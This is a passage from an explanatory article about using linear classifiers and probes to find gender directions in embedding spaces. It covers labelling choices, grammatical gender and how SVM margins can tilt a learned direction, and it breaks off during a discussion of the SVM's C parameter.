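# Finding gender boundaries in embedding spaces with linear classifiers, and what they show about bias

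## Background: embeddings, linear classifiers and what gender bias means

Language models represent words and texts as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that gives the coordinates of a point in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions. In many models, the points for words like *mother* and *queen* lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the points for *father* and *king* lie on the other. A linear classifier can find such a boundary from labelled examples. For about ten years, researchers have used this method and closely related ones to study gender bias in language technology, at first on single words and later on words in sentences. It is harder to determine how much a boundary reveals about bias, because a model may hold information about gender without using it, and may use it without treating anyone worse.

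### Where embeddings come from

The idea behind embeddings dates from the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in the same contexts.

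A computer can make the same guess by counting. The simplest embedding of a word is a vector that records how often every other word occurs within a few places of it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *pie* occurs 442 times near *cherry* and *computer* occurs 2 times. The same two counts are 60 and 0 for *strawberry*, 5 and 1,670 for *digital*, and 5 and 3,325 for *information*. Later methods such as word2vec, from 2013, replace the tens of thousands of counts with a few hundred numbers, which are still derived from nearby words.

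The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a result close to *queen*, so the step from *man* to *woman* is roughly parallel to the step from *king* to *queen*. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives this pattern from a small theoretical model in which each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and these attributes alone determine how often two words occur together. The model also accounts for the surprising finding that the pattern survives when researchers delete all the word pairs of a relation, such as king–queen and man–woman, from the text. Gender therefore seems to become a direction in the space because of the many ordinary contexts in which words appear, rather than because some sentences mention kings and queens together.

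Word2vec produces static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The vector for *bank* therefore has to combine the place that holds money with the edge of a river. BERT, GPT and later models produce contextual embeddings, which they compute from the whole sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of *bank*, which gets one vector when it appears near *withdraw* and another when it appears near *swimmer*. The static vector for *doctor* can reflect only how people write about doctors in general, whereas the contextual vector for *doctor* in "the doctor finished her shift" can also reflect the gender of *her*.

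### Linear classifiers and probes

A linear classifier sorts vectors into two classes with one formula:

f(x) = sign(w·x + b)

Here x is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant called the intercept. The product w·x is calculated by multiplying each number in x by the matching weight and adding up the results. If w·x + b is positive, the classifier outputs +1. Otherwise it outputs −1. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b is zero. It is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent of a plane in more than three.

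For example, suppose we keep only the Wikipedia counts for *computer* and *pie*, and set w to (1, −1) and b to 0. A word's score is then its *computer* count minus its *pie* count. *Digital* scores 1,665 and *information* 3,320, so both get +1. *Cherry* scores −440 and *strawberry* −60, so both get −1. A gender classifier applies the same kind of rule to female and male examples, but an algorithm chooses w and b from the labelled examples. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a common choice, places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples.

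The weights w point at right angles to the boundary. When the classes are female and male, researchers call w the gender direction, and w·x gives each embedding a gender score. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) looked for this direction in a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch. They collected contextual embeddings, each of 768 numbers, for the words in 60 gendered pairs, labelled them 0 for female and 1 for male, and fitted a linear SVM at successive stages of the model's training. The SVM's accuracy started at chance, 50%, and levelled off just above 92% after about 20 passes through the training text.

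A classifier of this sort is called a probe. Researchers train it to predict some property of the input from a model's vectors, after the model's own training, or a stage of it, has finished. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Probes for parts of speech, sentiment and many other properties work the same way.

### The he–she direction

The best-known gender direction predates most of this work and was found without an SVM. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a public word2vec embedding of Google News text, with 300 numbers per word. They subtracted the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* to get an axis with a male and a female end. They measured a word's bias by projecting its vector onto this axis, which amounts to computing w·x again, with the axis as w. Among occupations, *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*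 lay furthest towards *she*, and *maestro* and *skipper* lay furthest towards *he*.

A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction, partly because a word like *man* is also used as an exclamation and a verb. So Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John, and computed the difference between the two word vectors in each. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation, and they used it as the gender direction.

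To test whether the axis matches what people believe, the same team asked crowd workers in the United States, ten for each occupation, whether the job was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The ratings and the projections on the she–he axis had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The paper describes this correlation as strong, but the embedding and the crowd still place many occupations differently. The embedding does improve on counting neighbouring words. *Male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention what they find unusual, so a simple count would make *nurse* a male word. The embedding draws on the wider context and places *nurse* nearer to *female*.

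Another test in the 2016 paper is close to what later studies do with classifiers. For each pair, the team checked whether a given word lay closer to the female or the male member. When vectors have equal length, checking whether a word is closer to *she* than to *he* is the same as applying the formula above with w equal to *she* minus *he* and b equal to 0. This crude classifier agreed with the crd workers on 92% of the words they had listed as gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and on 89% of those they had listed as stereotypes, such as *sewing* and *football*. Because the boundary sorts both kinds of word about equally well, it cannot by itself separate definition from stereotype.

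Later work has also weakened the idea that one direction captures gender. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the information is spread over hundreds of directions, and Klein and colleagues found something similar in their Dutch model. A classifier using only the most informative of the 768 numbers reached about 77%, yet removing that number from the full set barely changed the result.

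### Readable, used, unequal

Three claims about gender and embeddings are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence:

- Gender is *readable* if a classifier can recover it from the vectors.
- The model *uses* the gender direction if changing the vectors along it, and nothing else, changes what the model does.
- There is *outcome bias* if the system treats people of different genders differently, for example by making more errors about women than about men.

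A successful probe shows only that gender can be read from the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, gives two reasons not to conclude more. A vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also have learned to detect a different property that correlates with the one of interest.

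Whether a model uses gender depends on the task. To continue "Every son loves" with *his*, a model needs information about the gender of *son*, and a model trained on ordinary English will have it. Using gender in this task harms nobody. Suppose a shop then trains a small classifier on that model's embeddings to sort customers' letters into billing and delivery. A probe would still find gender in the embeddings, but the classifier may give the gender direction no weight, so that letters from a mother and a father about the same lost parcel are sorted the same way. In that case gender is readable from the embeddings, but the sorting doesn't use it and it does no harm there.

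In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) asked language models to draft emails, job applications and resignation letters, ending each request with an instruction to sign off with a name common among women or among men. A linear probe could classify the name's gender with up to 72% accuracy, but the name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or wording of the drafts. Phrasing the request with features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as *maybe* and *isn't it?*, did lead to plainer and less formal drafts. The contrast between the probe and draft results is weaker because the probe ran on a small Llama model, while the tested drafts appear to come from GPT-4. Even so, a study that looked only at names would have missed the difference in treatment.

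The word *bias* has several meanings here. Bolukbasi and colleagues use it for a projection in a vector space, and their example of harm, a search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's in a search for computer scientists, is hypothetical. Klein and colleagues also call the gender score "bias". Engineers use the word for the intercept b, which has nothing to do with prejudice. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 155 never defined it; 94 of those relied on a mathematical measure alone. They argue that a slant is not in itself a harm, and give the example of a model that offers flu shots to older adults first. That seems right, and it is a good reason to call a number on the gender axis a *gender score* and keep *outcome bias* for effects on people.

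### Four senses of gender

The label "female" on a training example can mean several things, and a classifier is trained the same way whichever meaning the researcher intended.

*Mother* is female by definition. Linguists call this lexical gender, a property of the word that does not depend on any actual person. Cao and Daumé (2019) give the sentence about the son as an example in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, pointing out that it refers to no particular son, yet *his* is the likely pronoun.

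Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes for agreement. The French word for table, for example, is feminine, though tables themselves have no gender. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in machine translation, treats the gender of such nouns as purely a feature of word form and excludes them from any evaluation of bias. Embeddings still pick up grammatical gender. Klein and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison by Hila Gonen and others, which found that in German and in Italian, nouns for inanimate things were closer together when they shared a grammatical gender, relative to English translations of the same pairs. A gender classifier trained on Italian nouns may end up detecting word endings.

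The gender associated with *nurse* or *librarian* is a stereotype. Neither English grammar nor the definition of *librarian* implies that the cousin in "My cousin is a librarian" is a woman, but Cao and Daumé note that many speakers will infer it. Some languages mix this sense of gender with the others. In Dutch, *verpleger* (nurse) was historically the male form and is now used for everyone, while *verpleegster* means only a female nurse. The score of a Dutch occupation word can therefore reflect its ending as well as the stereotype about the job.

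Last, gender is a fact about a person. Text gives only indirect evidence of it, through names, pronouns and titles, and this evidence can mislead. For example, Cao and Daumé mention that some men who perform in drag go by *she* on stage and *he* off stage. Outcome bias concerns gender in this sense. To compare a system's error rates for women and men, a researcher has to know each person's gender, which a score for the word *nurse* doesn't provide.

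### Two classes

Most studies treat gender as binary. Of the 151 papers on gender bias that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 138 did so. Researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in 114 of the 138, usually explaining that the available labelled data had only two classes. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, cite an earlier survey of 176 articles, of which more than 93% treated gender as binary. Work on languages other than English looks a little broader. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that about 68% of studies use only male and female terms and 17% include non-binary people.

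The restriction to two genders suits a linear classifier, whose formula has only two outputs. It also means the classifier will put *nonbinary*, or a sentence about someone who goes by *they*, on either the female or the male side. A gender score near zero doesn't reliably identify these cases, because the word could combine both associations or, like *gravel*, have nothing to do with gender.

Using two classes can also build in assumptions about bodies. The 2016 paper treated ovarian cancer and prostate cancer as an appropriate she–he pair to keep when removing stereotypes. Hafner and colleagues object that this ties pronouns to anatomy and excludes women who have a prostate. They also tested 16 language models on openings such as "The person who has testosterone is". Some models gave random nouns for non-human things a higher probability than words like *genderqueer*, so gender scores for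 those words may be little more than noise.

People outside the two classes also experience the effects when they use language models. In April 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026, *ProText*) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, rewrite 640 short texts. When a text referred to its main character as *he* or *she*, the models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When a text used *they* or no pronoun, the models often supplied a gendered one, *she* for a nurse and *he* for a doctor. For a neutral term such as *healthcare worker*, they chose *he* more often than *she*.

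## Choosing the labelled examples and extracting their vectors

A linear classifier finds whatever difference best separates the two sets of examples a researcher gives it. If one set contains *mother* and *queen* and the other contains *father* and *king*, that difference is mostly gender. Other sets that also seem to be about gender can produce a boundary that means something quite different. With contextual embeddings, the researcher also has to choose the sentences, the layer of the model and the number of occurrences of each word. Readers can't infer any of these choices from an accuracy figure alone.

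### Female words and male words

The most direct choice is words that are female or male by definition. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) used 82 pairs, such as he–she and son–daughter, to follow how gender emerged in a small English language model as it trained on Wikipedia. A classifier trained on such words shows only whether the embeddings place words for women apart from words for men.

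Choosing the examples in pairs helps because the two words in each pair share most of their meaning apart from gender. *King* and *queen* both refer to royalty, so a classifier can't use royalty to separate the classes. If one class contained *king* and *soldier* and the other contained *aunt* and *nun*, a classifier could do well by detecting rank or religion.

To get a gender direction, the same team fitted an SVM to only 18 words that earlier studies had used. They left out *guy* and *gal* because the results were better without them, and suspected that rare words distort the measure. They may be right, but this lets the results influence the choice of examples. The risk looks small here, since the boundary from the short list correlated very strongly with the one from the 82 pairs.

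### Gender-specific words and neutral words

Bolukbasi and colleagues trained an SVM in 2016 for a different purpose. Their method for removing bias was meant to leave words like *queen* and *father* alone, so they needed to know which of the three million words and phrases in the Google News embedding are gendered by definition. From 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, they picked out those whose dictionary definition contained a word such as *female*, *man* or *sister*, then went through these by hand and kept 218. They applied a strict standard, counting *vest* as neutral although it is defined as a men's undergarment.

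These 218 words formed one class and the other 26,159 formed the second. The team trained a linear SVM with the default C = 1.0, where C controls how heavily the SVM penalises training examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary. They then ran it on the rest of the three million words and ended up with 6,449 gender-specific words.

*He*, *she*, *king* and *queen* are all among the 218 gender-specific words, so the SVM learns to put all four on the same side of its boundary, opposite neutral words such as *shoes*. The score w·x + b measures how gender-specific a word is, regardless of which gender. A plot in the paper shows gender direction and gender specificity separately, with the projection on *she* minus *he* on the horizontal axis and the distance from the SVM's boundary on the vertical axis. This SVM is therefore not evidence of a flat boundary between female and male words.

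The classifier's raw accuracy of well over 99% is also easy to misread, because so few words are gender-specific that calling every word neutral would be 99.2% accurate. Its F-score was 0.627 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of words it flags as gender-specific that really are with the share of all gender-specific words that it flags. In a separate test that gave both classes equal weight, accuracy averaged 95.1%.

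A classifier can have a high balanced accuracy and only a modest F-score. One that correctly labels 95% of each class would find 207 of the 218 gender-specific words, but it would also mislabel about 1,300 neutral words as gender-specific. The longer list of 6,449 words probably contains many errors too.

### Stereotyped words and circular labels

Researchers can also use words like *sewing* and *football*, which are female or male only by stereotype. The labels for these words have to come from people, because the aim is to test whether the embeddings place words where people's stereotypes would put them. In the 2016 paper, the crowd workers' list of definitional words and their list of stereotyped words each had 50 female and 50 male entries.

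How well the axis matches the workers' judgments depends on the pair of words that defines it. The woman–man axis matched them on 90% of the definitional words and 83% of the stereotyped ones. The Mary–John axis matched them on 75% and 87%, so an axis built from first names seems to capture stereotypes better than definitions.

Labels can also come from employment statistics. Klein and colleagues label an occupation stereotypically female if women make up more than half of its workforce in the Netherlands. This rule doesn't depend on the vectors, but it is crude because it puts tour guides, 64% of whom are women, in the same class as pharmacy assistants, 93% of whom are women.

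A third option is to take the labels from the vectors themselves, which makes the result circular. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) projected the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, a static embedding, onto *he* minus *she*. They labelled the 7,500 words with the largest projections male-biased, the 7,500 at the other end female-biased, and 7,500 near the middle neutral. A linear SVM then separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy.

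The labelling method guarantees that a linear classifier can separate the two classes. If g is the vector *he* minus *she* and x is a word's vector, then g·x is above some value for every word labelled male and below some lower value for every word labelled female, because the labels were assigned from the extremes of g·x. A classifier with w = g, and with b chosen to put the boundary between those two values, therefore makes no mistakes. This doesn't depend on language. If someone replaced all 150,000 vectors with random numbers, picked any two to stand for *he* and *she*, and labelled the extremes in the same way, a flat boundary would still separate the classes perfectly.

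Ravfogel and colleagues chose such words because they were testing a method for removing gender and wanted a strong signal to remove. The 100% is a sensible starting point for that test, but it is not evidence that the embedding separates gender. Getting such evidence requires labels from a dictionary, people or statistics.

### Texts

A text can be about a woman, carry a woman's signature, or have features more common in women's writing. Van Koevering and Field probed one small Llama model for the last two. They could recover the writing style much more easily than the gender of the name in the sign-off, and the style stayed easy to recover whether the name was a woman's or a man's. We can therefore learn little about one kind of label from a classifier trained on the other.

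How well a linear probe separates texts about women from texts about men depends heavily on how many of the texts mention gender. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, built 340 contexts from professions, traits and activities, and wrote each one twice, changing only a gender marker such as *man* or *woman*. They also wrote neutral versions about a *person* or an *individual*, and gave these random labels. They trained probes on six open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, and measured success by AUC, the probability that a random text of one class scores higher than a random text of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUC was about 1.0 when every sentence had a marker, but fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 in more realistic mixtures of marked and neutral sentences.

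A simplified version of their formula explains the drop. Suppose that a share α of the texts has a marker, that the markers separate perfectly, and that the neutral texts score halfway between the two groups. Now draw one text with a male label and one with a female label. If at least one of them has a marker, the male text scores higher, as it should. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², the order is a coin toss. So:

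AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

This gives 1.0 with α = 1, 0.755 with α = 0.3, and 0.595 with α = 0.1. The language model is the same in all three cases. Under these assumptions, a more complicated classifier would do no better, because the neutral texts contain nothing for it to detect.

The sentence "The nurse finished the shift" has no gender marker, but the occupation hints at a gender. A probe can't benefit from such hints when the labels are random, but on a real corpus it could score higher than the formula allows by relying on stereotypes.

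### Getting vectors out of a contextual model

A researcher using a static embedding only has to look up each word's vector, but a contextual model produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a word at each of its layers, or successive stages of processing.

A classifier's accuracy depends on which layer the vectors come from. Van Koevering and Field reached 72% accuracy on names using layer 5 of a 28-layer Llama model, while most of the other layers gave between 61% and 68%. Hai and Li use the middle layer of each model for their main results, and Klein and colleagues use the last. Earlier research suggests that lower layers capture more of a word's form and higher layers more of its meaning, though Klein and colleagues think their final-layer vectors probably mix the two. Reporting the best of 28 layers also slightly overstates accuracy, because the top score will be partly due to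 chance.

Which vector to extract also depends on the type of model. In "the doctor finished her shift", the vector for *doctor* can reflect *her* in a model like BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once. GPT and Llama models process text from left to right, so they compute the vector for *doctor* before they reach *her*. To capture the pronoun in these models, a researcher has to use the vector for *her* or a later word, or average the vectors across the sentence.

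Models also split rarer words into pieces, and Klein and colleagues average the vectors of the pieces to get one vector per word. This is standard practice, but it can give word endings a lot of influence. If a model splits *verpleegster* (female nurse) into *verpleeg* and *ster*, half of the average comes from an ending that many other female occupation words share. Hai and Li average over all the words in a sentence, so their vector for "the woman is a doctor" includes the vector for *woman*, which makes the near-perfect scores on marked sentences less surprising.

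Klein and colleagues limited each word to 200 occurrences so that common words such as *vrouw* (woman) would not dominate the female class. Some words were much rarer, with *peetmoeder* (godmother) occurring 3 times and *barones* (baroness) 8 times. In total they had 5,170 male and 4,798 female vectors. The paper describes the list as 60 pairs, but its table of occurrences contains 31 pairs, or 62 words, so the 60 may be a count of words. Either way, the nearly 10,000 vectors come from a few dozen words, so they are much weaker evidence about new words than the same number of vectors from different words would be.

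Ambiguous words are also a problem. The Dutch word *zij* means both *she* and *they*, and *haar* means both *her* and *hair*. Klein and colleagues dropped both, along with their male counterparts. They could have used grammatical tags to pick out the right sense, but all the senses of a word start from the same vector inside BERT and only separate in later layers, so they expected some unrelated variation to remain. The drawback is that their gender direction is based mostly on family words and titles, without the pronouns that people use most often to indicate gender.

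### Keeping each word on one side of the split

To check a classifier, researchers train it on some of the examples and test it on the rest. With contextual embeddings, splitting the vectors at random gives a misleading result. Suppose 160 of the 200 vectors for *moeder* (mother) are used for training and 40 for testing. The vectors vary with the sentence but still have a lot in common, so the classifier can get the 40 right by recognising *moeder* and repeating its label, without having found anything that *moeder* shares with *zus* (sister).

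Klein and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data by word. They divide the words into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been the test set, so all occurrences of a word are on the same side of the split. Hai and Li do the equivalent for sentences, keeping all sentences built from the same context together and never separating the two members of a pair.

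Splitting by word still leaves some related words in both the training and test sets. Of the 62 Dutch words, 18 are *vader*, *moeder*, *zoon* and *dochter* (father, mother, son and daughter) or compounds of them, such as *schoonmoeder* (mother-in-law). A classifier trained on *moeder* and tested on *schoonmoeder* has an easier task than one tested on an unrelated word. The 218 English words of Bolukbasi and colleagues have only one vector each, but they raise the same problem because they include *girl*, *girls*, *teenage girl* and *teenage girls*. Grouping words by stem before splitting them would make the test stricter.

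### Separating grammatical gender from social gender

In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with the noun in gender, as in *la buena enfermera* (the good female nurse) and *el buen enfermero* (the good male nurse). *La* also goes with *mesa* (table). Since embeddings are learned from neighbouring words, the vector for *mesa* partly resembles the vector for *mujer* (woman).

In languages with grammatical gender, the vectors of masculine nouns tend to lie closer to "he" and those of feminine nouns closer to "she", even when the nouns name inanimate things. Hila Gonen and colleagues give two Italian examples in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019). On the axis from *lei* (she) to *lui* (he), the masculine noun *secolo* (century) scores 0.073 and the feminine noun *zuppa* (soup) scores −0.079. Onnis and Lim found the same tendency across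 26 languages in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*. It persisted when they compared words for the same object, such as a spoon, which is masculine in Italian (*cucchiaio*) and feminine in Spanish (*cuchara*).

*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammatical gender has a larger effect on embeddings than the gender bias attached to topics. It also reports that both effects may weaken if researchers first reduce every word in the training text to its dictionary form, which removes most grammatical agreement.

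Using only words for people as examples doesn't separate grammatical gender from meaning. The Spanish words *mujer* (woman) and *enfermera* (female nurse) are grammatically feminine and also refer to women, so a boundary between such words and their male counterparts could reflect either property.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) proposed separate directions for grammatical and semantic gender in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*. To find the grammatical direction, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the average and spread of each class to find a direction that separates them. This direction predicted grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. To find the semantic direction, they took pairs such as *mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man) and found the main direction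 of their differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English.

The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.389, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the overlap. If d is the semantic direction and g the grammatical one, both of length 1, the corrected semantic direction is:

d′ = d − (d·g)g

Here d·g is 0.389, so the formula subtracts 0.389g, leaving a vector at right angles to g. On the corrected axis, most Spanish nouns for objects, such as those for *map* and *spoon*, lay near zero. The male and female forms of occupations stayed on opposite sides, with the female forms further from zero. Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the sign of bias, since *enfermera* (female nurse) should be on the female side anyway.

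One weakness is that they list *woman* among the example nouns that define the grammatical direction. If that direction contains some real female–male meaning, subtracting it removes part of what the researchers want to measure. Even so, the general approach has some outside support. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) found that after they removed the grammatical signal, bias scores from a standard word-association test agreed better with measurements of people's implicit bias in different countries.

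*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) extended the idea to BERT-type models of Spanish and French. Xiao and Li used nearly 6,000 nouns in each language, excluding those for people, occupations, family members and animals. They estimated the grammatical gender direction in three ways and removed it from the vectors. Removing a good direction should close the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects but preserve the gap between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*.

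| Method | Gap between object nouns removed | Gap between occupation pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 93% | 82% |
| Linear SVM | 77% | 80% |
| LDA | 44% | 87% |

The simplest method gave the best balance, so the direction at right angles to an SVM's boundary isn't necessarily the best estimate of a gender direction. The figures need some caution because the paper defines its measure inconsistently. One formula measures gaps along the direction the researchers have just removed, where every vector scores zero. The results make sense only if the researchers measured gaps along the semantic direction, as described in another passage.

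Xiao and Li also compared neutral template sentences with sentences from Wikipedia, using class averages. The templates removed more of the gap between object nouns in all six combinations of language and model. But on the paper's main score, which balances the two aims, the templates did better than unweighted Wikipedia sentences in only three of the six. The paper's conclusion that templates are better than every natural alternative is therefore too strong.

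None of this carries over directly to Dutch. Klein and colleagues point out that Dutch doesn't systematically mark nouns for objects as masculine or feminine, so there is no list of such nouns for building a separate grammatical direction. They suggest separating the effect of endings from that of stereotypes by inventing occupations, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, whose endings differ in gender but that nobody has stereotypes about.

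## Training the classifier and seeing what its boundary follows

If one flat boundary separates the female vectors from the male ones, countless others do too, because turning or shifting it slightly usually leaves every example on the same side. Each training method has its own rule for picking one. The choice may make little difference to accuracy, but it determines the gender direction and therefore the gender score of every word outside the training examples. For example, *engineer* can score as male under one rule and neutral under another in the same embedding.

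### The widest margin

Each male example has the label y = +1, and each female example has the label y = −1. A boundary puts an example on the correct side when y(w·x + b) is positive. The classes are linearly separable when a single w and b do this for every example.

A vector's signed distance from the boundary is:

(w·x + b)/|w|

Here |w| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Doubling both w and b doubles w·x + b but leaves the boundary where it was. Researchers who compare scores from two classifiers, such as classifiers from two stages of a model's training, therefore need to divide each score by its classifier's |w| first.

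An SVM maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Because the length of w is free, the SVM sets the scale so that y(w·x + b) equals 1 for the nearest examples. Their distance is then 1/|w|, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w. This rule dates from 1965 and works only for separable classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended it to classes that overlap. The usual "soft-margin" version is:

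minimise ½|w|² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i

The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the margin's edge on its own side. It is 0 for an example on or beyond that edge, and more than 1 for an example on the wrong side of the boundary. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. A high C favors getting the training examples right, even if the margin is narrow, while a low C allows some violations in exchange for a wider margin.

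Only the support vectors affect w, so deleting any other example wouldn't change it. The support vectors are the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

Cortes and Vapnik justify wide margins in terms of prediction. They show that, for separable classes, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, regardless of how many dimensions the space has. This is a good reason to use an SVM to sort new words into female and male, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction of w reflects only gender.

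### Four words on two axes

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Each word has two numbers, one for gender, with male positive, and one for occupation, with engineers at 1 and nurses at −1.

| Word | Gender, occupation | Distance with w = (1, 0) | Distance with w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| male engineer | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| male nurse | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| female nurse | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
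| female engineer | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |

The male nurse and the female engineer lie further out on the gender axis than the male engineer and the female nurse, which could happen if writers stress gender where it is unexpected. Each gender has one engineer and one nurse, so knowing a word's occupation doesn't help predict its gender.

The gender axis alone, w = (1, 0) with b = 0, sorts all four words correctly with a margin of 1. The SVM instead finds w = (0.5, 0.5) with b = 0, which has the widest margin. It gives both male words a score of 1 and both female words a score of −1. The length of this w is about 0.71, so the margin is 1/0.71, or 1.41. The learned gender direction is tilted 45 degrees from the gender axis towards the occupation axis.

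A genderless word for an engineer, at (0, 1), scores 0 on the gender axis, but the SVM gives it 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, towards male. It gives a genderless word for a nurse, at (0, −1), a score of −0.5, towards female. A researcher who read these scores as bias would report that the embedding links engineering with men and nursing with women, although both words score 0 on the gender axis.

Choosing the examples in pairs doesn't prevent this. Subtracting the female engineer from the male engineer gives (4, 0), and so does subtracting the female nurse from the male nurse. The words in each pair therefore differ only in gender. The SVM can't use that fact, because its formula contains a label for each word but no information about which words are paired. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) makes the same point about the SVM, logistic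 regression and LDA, which all ignore pairing and tilt away from the direction that best separates paired data, though the SVM tilted least in the paper's comparison.

### Why the tilt widens the margin

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this is a general problem. Their Lemma 3.1 assumes that the vectors are fixed and centred on zero, and it has three further conditions, given here for gender and occupation:

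- Some of the numbers in each vector depend on gender, and the rest describe occupation.
- The gender numbers alone separate the classes without error.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the best gender-only classifier, the occupation numbers also separate the classes.

Under these conditions, the classifier with the widest margin always gives some weight to occupation, even though a classifier could reach 100% accuracy without using occupation.

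The four-word example meets all three conditions. The words nearest to the gender-only boundary are the male engineer and the female nurse, and occupation separates those two perfectly. The condition doesn't involve the male nurse and the female engineer, which lie further away. A correlation among a few examples is therefore enough to meet it, even if that correlation is absent from the data as a whole.

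We can see why the margin grows by turning the direction w from the gender axis towards occupation. At an angle t, w is (cos t, sin t), which has length 1, so the male engineer is cos t + sin t from the boundary and the male nurse is 3 cos t − sin t from it. The female nurse and the female engineer, respectively, are at the same distances on the other side.

| Tilt | Male engineer, female nurse | Male nurse, female engineer | Margin |
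|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 1.22 | 2.64 | 1.22 |
| 30° | 1.37 | 2.10 | 1.37 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The tilt moves the two stereotypical words away from the boundary, because their occupation now counts in the same direction as their gender. It brings the other two words closer, but they started farther away. The proof of the lemma generalizes this argument by showing that, for a small enough tilt, all the nearest examples move away from the boundary and none of the others ends up closer than the old margin.

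Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse, that when gender is a single number, as it is here, the boundary tilts only if occupation separates the nearest examples. Suppose we add another male nurse at (1, −1), as close to the gender-only boundary as the male engineer. This one word removes the whole tilt and returns the SVM to w = (1, 0), because any turn that moves the boundary away from the male engineer now brings it closer to the new nurse. If the new nurse is at (1.5, −1) instead, a tilt of 14 degrees remains. Adding male nurses to a word list will therefore help only if some of them lie near the boundary.

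The lemma guarantees only that the tilt isn't zero. If occupation varied only between −0.1 and 0.1 in the four-word example, the tilt would be about 6 degrees and the genderless engineer would score 0.01, too small to notice. Real embeddings also break the lemma's assumptions, because they have no separate numbers for gender and occupation, and the classes often overlap, as in Klein and colleagues' Dutch model.

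Kumar and colleagues argue that overlap makes the tilt worse, since a classifier that can't get everything right from gender alone gains accuracy by using any feature that correlates with it. I think that is right, but it doesn't show how large the tilt is in a given embedding. In their experiments on real text, they address this indirectly by projecting out the direction and measuring what else is lost.

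### How C and the scale of the vectors change the direction

The 45-degree tilt in the four-word example needs a C of at least 1/4. At C = 0.1 the tilt is about 20 degrees, and at C = 1/24 or less there is none. A C that small penalizes slack so lightly that the SVM keeps w too short for any word to lie beyond the edge of the margin. Every word then contributes to w with the same weight, so w points from the average of the female vectors to the average of the male ones.

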